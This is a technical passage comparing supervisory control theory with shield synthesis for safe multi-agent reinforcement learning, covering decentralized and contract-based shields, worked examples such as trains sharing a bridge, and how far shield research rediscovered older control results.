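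Supervisory control theory covers part of shield synthesis, explaining why local models make supervisors too strict, why intersection preserves safety, and why progress needs a separate check. But it mostly splits a problem by requirement or component, so dividing one agent's state space into regions is a different decomposition. The guarantees between cars resemble the interfaces between levels of a factory. In the factory, though, the engineer checks a fixed design, while the cars' shields allow policies the agents have not yet learned.

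### Shields for agents that cannot communicate

A designer can use co-observability to check whether supervisors with different observations can together enforce a given language exactly. If the supervisors can communicate, supervisor localization turns a global supervisor into local controllers that together exert the same control.

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Daniel Melcer, Christopher Amato and Stavros Tripakis also start from a central solution, but their agents do not communicate. They published a successor for general partially observable environments in 2024 and a paper on learned shields in 2025. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites all three papers.

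Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that decentralizes a central shield by giving each agent a list of actions it may choose. For each pair of a central shield state and an observation, the algorithm starts with one joint action known to be safe, then tries to add actions to each agent's list. It keeps an addition only if every joint action the agents could then choose is safe and each agent can still identify the central shield's next state from its own information.

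Each agent controls only its own actions, so co-observability reduces to observability for each agent separately. No voting rule can help, because no two agents vote on the same action.

The requirement that each agent can identify the shield's state is stricter than observability. Suppose a robot cannot tell whether another robot is in room 3 or room 4, but the same actions are safe for it in either case. The shield's state may differ between the two cases, but the robot can act correctly without knowing which state it is. Adalat and colleagues require only that each agent can work out its own list of allowed actions, which is closer to the condition in supervisory control.

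The two users who share resources A and B show how much communication can matter. When they reported to each other under localization, their local controllers matched the central supervisor. If they can neither observe each other nor receive reports, and both are ever allowed to take A, they could hold it at the same time. The same is true of B. Each job needs both resources, so a design that is safe and never blocks must permanently exclude one user. Either user could be excluded, so there are two best solutions, and neither allows everything the other does.

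The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues has to make such choices as it enlarges the lists, and the result can depend on the order in which it tries the additions. Unlike Overkamp and van Schuppen's search for maximal solutions, it always stops if the central shield is finite and there are finitely many actions, observations and agents, because the lists can then grow only finitely many times.

These results therefore cover the question of when local observations are enough. Melcer and colleagues go further by giving a practical way to construct lists when the agents cannot reproduce the central shield exactly.

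### Agents that act at the same moment

The two trains that must not enter a bridge in the same round had no most permissive pair of separate shields, in line with Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 warning about simultaneous events. Adalat and colleagues use the same situation as their first example. With 1 for "go" and 0 for "wait", the safe joint actions are

{(0,0), (1,0), (0,1)}.

If each agent has its own list, the agents may choose any pair in R₁ × R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the two lists. Adalat and colleagues call such a product a rectangle. There are two largest safe rectangles:

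{0,1} × {0} and {0} × {0,1}.

Each allows two of the three safe joint actions, and any rectangle that contained both would also contain (1,1).

Even if both agents have observed the complete state before they choose, neither knows the other's current choice. Ordinary supervisory control can express this problem by having agent 1 choose first and hiding its choice from agent 2. For agent 2, "go" is then legal if agent 1 has chosen to wait and illegal otherwise. Agent 2 cannot tell whether agent 1 has chosen to wait, and nobody else controls agent 2's action, so the requirement is not co-observable. The designer faces the same kind of choice as in the laser room.

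A more cautious rule allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. For two agents, this leaves only (0,0). Brorholt and colleagues use an equivalent example to explain why a local shield may count an observation as safe only if every global state that produces it is safe. If one safe global state were enough, "go" would count as safe for both agents.

The cautious rule does even worse with three agents of whom at most one may go. An agent that waits cannot stop the other two from going together, so even waiting fails the test. Ten such agents have 11 safe joint actions, one in which everybody waits and ten in which exactly one agent goes. The best separate lists allow only two of them.

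Adalat and colleagues use contracts to choose among the possible splits. A contract gives each agent a temporal requirement, such as "agent 2 always waits", that the other agents may rely on. The program checks all the requirements at once, so agents can depend on one another in a circle. In the final game, a state is winning if there is a rectangle whose joint actions all keep the system in winning states.

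Restricting joint actions to a rectangle, with a separate list of allowed actions for each agent, does not shrink the set of winning states for a given contract. Any safe joint action (a₁, a₂) is itself the rectangle {a₁} × {a₂}, so the separate lists can allow a safe move whenever a central shield for the same contract would have one. The restriction reduces only the agents' freedom within those states. Each agent must still be able to work out its own list from what it observes.

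In one of their test problems, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always be able to return through any door it has entered or passed. Without promises, the runner's shield must allow for a holder walking away, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. Under the contract, each holder promises to stay on its plate until the runner has reached the goal, so the runner can cross.

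The program prepares a library of safe contracts before training. During training, a bandit algorithm tries each contract for a block of episodes, tracks recent team reward, and favours contracts that have done well or that it has rarely tried. It changes contracts only between episodes, so a single safety proof covers each episode.

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning algorithms and variants in six environments. Where ordinary separate shields were available, contracts increased reward and brought it closer to that of a learner with central control. In three environments, no ordinary separate shield existed for the chosen requirement, because each agent's list of allowed actions had to be safe against anything the others might do.

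They also prove that if some contract in the library allows an optimal safe policy, then the best policy across all its contracts is optimal. Including such a contract is difficult. The search covers only short formulas, and its construction still uses the joint state space of all the agents, which the method for the cars was designed to avoid.

Researchers knew long before shields that there is no best split. Choosing among safe splits by measured reward while the agents learn is new compared with the supervisory work on maximal solutions.

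### How much the shield papers rediscovered

Some papers derive results close to those in supervisory control without citing that field. Corsi and colleagues list 48 references, none by Ramadge or Wonham, though they do cite work on controlled invariance and symbolic control, which are other branches of control theory. They write that similar composition operations were known for a richer class of requirements, but call the use of these operations in safety shielding novel. Ramadge and Wonham had already combined separately computed optimal supervisors in their survey and identified conflict as the obstacle.

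Carr and colleagues cite 42 works, none of them on supervisory control. That older literature had closely studied whether an intersection that preserves safety also leaves a way to continue, a question that also arises with their sub-shields.

But the two fields were never completely separate, since several people have worked in both:

- **Rüdiger Ehlers** wrote the 2016 comparison of supervisory control and reactive synthesis with Lafortune and others. He was also an author of the 2017 paper that applied shields to reinforcement learning, and of the 2021 paper on factored shields.
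- **Stavros Tripakis** published one of the standard undecidability results for decentralized supervisors in 2004. He later worked with Melcer and Amato on decentralized shields.
- **Anne-Kathrin Schmuck** worked with Moor and Majumdar on the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control, and later on the shields that adjust a learned policy's probabilities.

In later work on shields, Anand and colleagues trace the idea of shielding to runtime monitoring of programs and to "formal supervision of feedback control software in engineering".

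Even the papers without such citations have authors who have written with these people. Ufuk Topcu, one of Carr's coauthors, wrote the 2017 and 2021 shield papers with Ehlers. Kaushik Mallik, one of Corsi's coauthors, has published on symbolic control with Majumdar and Schmuck. A missing citation therefore does not show that a paper's authors did not know of supervisory control.

Some individual results in shield synthesis are rediscoveries of results from supervisory control, especially the intersection of safety shields and the removal of dead ends. Calling shield synthesis as a whole a rediscovery would be misleading, because people familiar with supervisory control helped develop it. Some similarities also have a common origin in games and fixed-point algorithms, so they need not have been borrowed from one field by the other.

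### What the work on shields added

Supervisors and shields both leave open the choice among allowed actions, but shield researchers also measure how learned policies make that choice.

In the line of cars, Brorholt and colleagues scored driving by adding up the gaps between the cars, so a lower score meant closer driving. Under the same distributed shield, random choices scored 71,871 on average. Training the agents one after another reduced the score to as little as 26,435, while a single learner that chose all nine accelerations barely improved on random choice. Neither approach caused a safety violation in the evaluation. Training the agents one after another does not guarantee the lowest total score, because each agent optimizes only its own gap.

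Many shields apply to systems with continuous positions and speeds, which basic supervisory control does not model. Corsi and colleagues divide these quantities into cells and assume that an action may lead to any cell the real system could reach. This assumption preserves safety, but the most permissive shield for the cells may forbid actions that are safe in the real system. A finer grid can reduce the number of safe actions forbidden, but the shield then takes longer to compute.

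As Alshiekh and colleagues did earlier, Brorholt and colleagues and Carr and colleagues compute safety shields using only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are.

Probabilities matter more for progress. If a finite system is nonblocking and every enabled event has at least some fixed positive probability, the system reaches a marked state with probability one, because from every state it has a positive chance of following a path to one. Carr and colleagues use a similar idea when they require that an agent can reach its goal with probability one. They acknowledge that a shield cannot force the agent to reach the goal without further assumptions about how the agent chooses its actions, and that there is no upper limit on the number of steps this may take.

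Designers who measure reward also have a reason to question maximal permissiveness. Adalat and colleagues point out that a long list of allowed actions may contain many poor choices and still exclude the joint action that earns the most. A stricter contract can make it easier for agents to learn to cooperate. Overkamp and van Schuppen had a similar concern about maximal decentralized solutions, but their model had no reward to distinguish important strings from unimportant ones.
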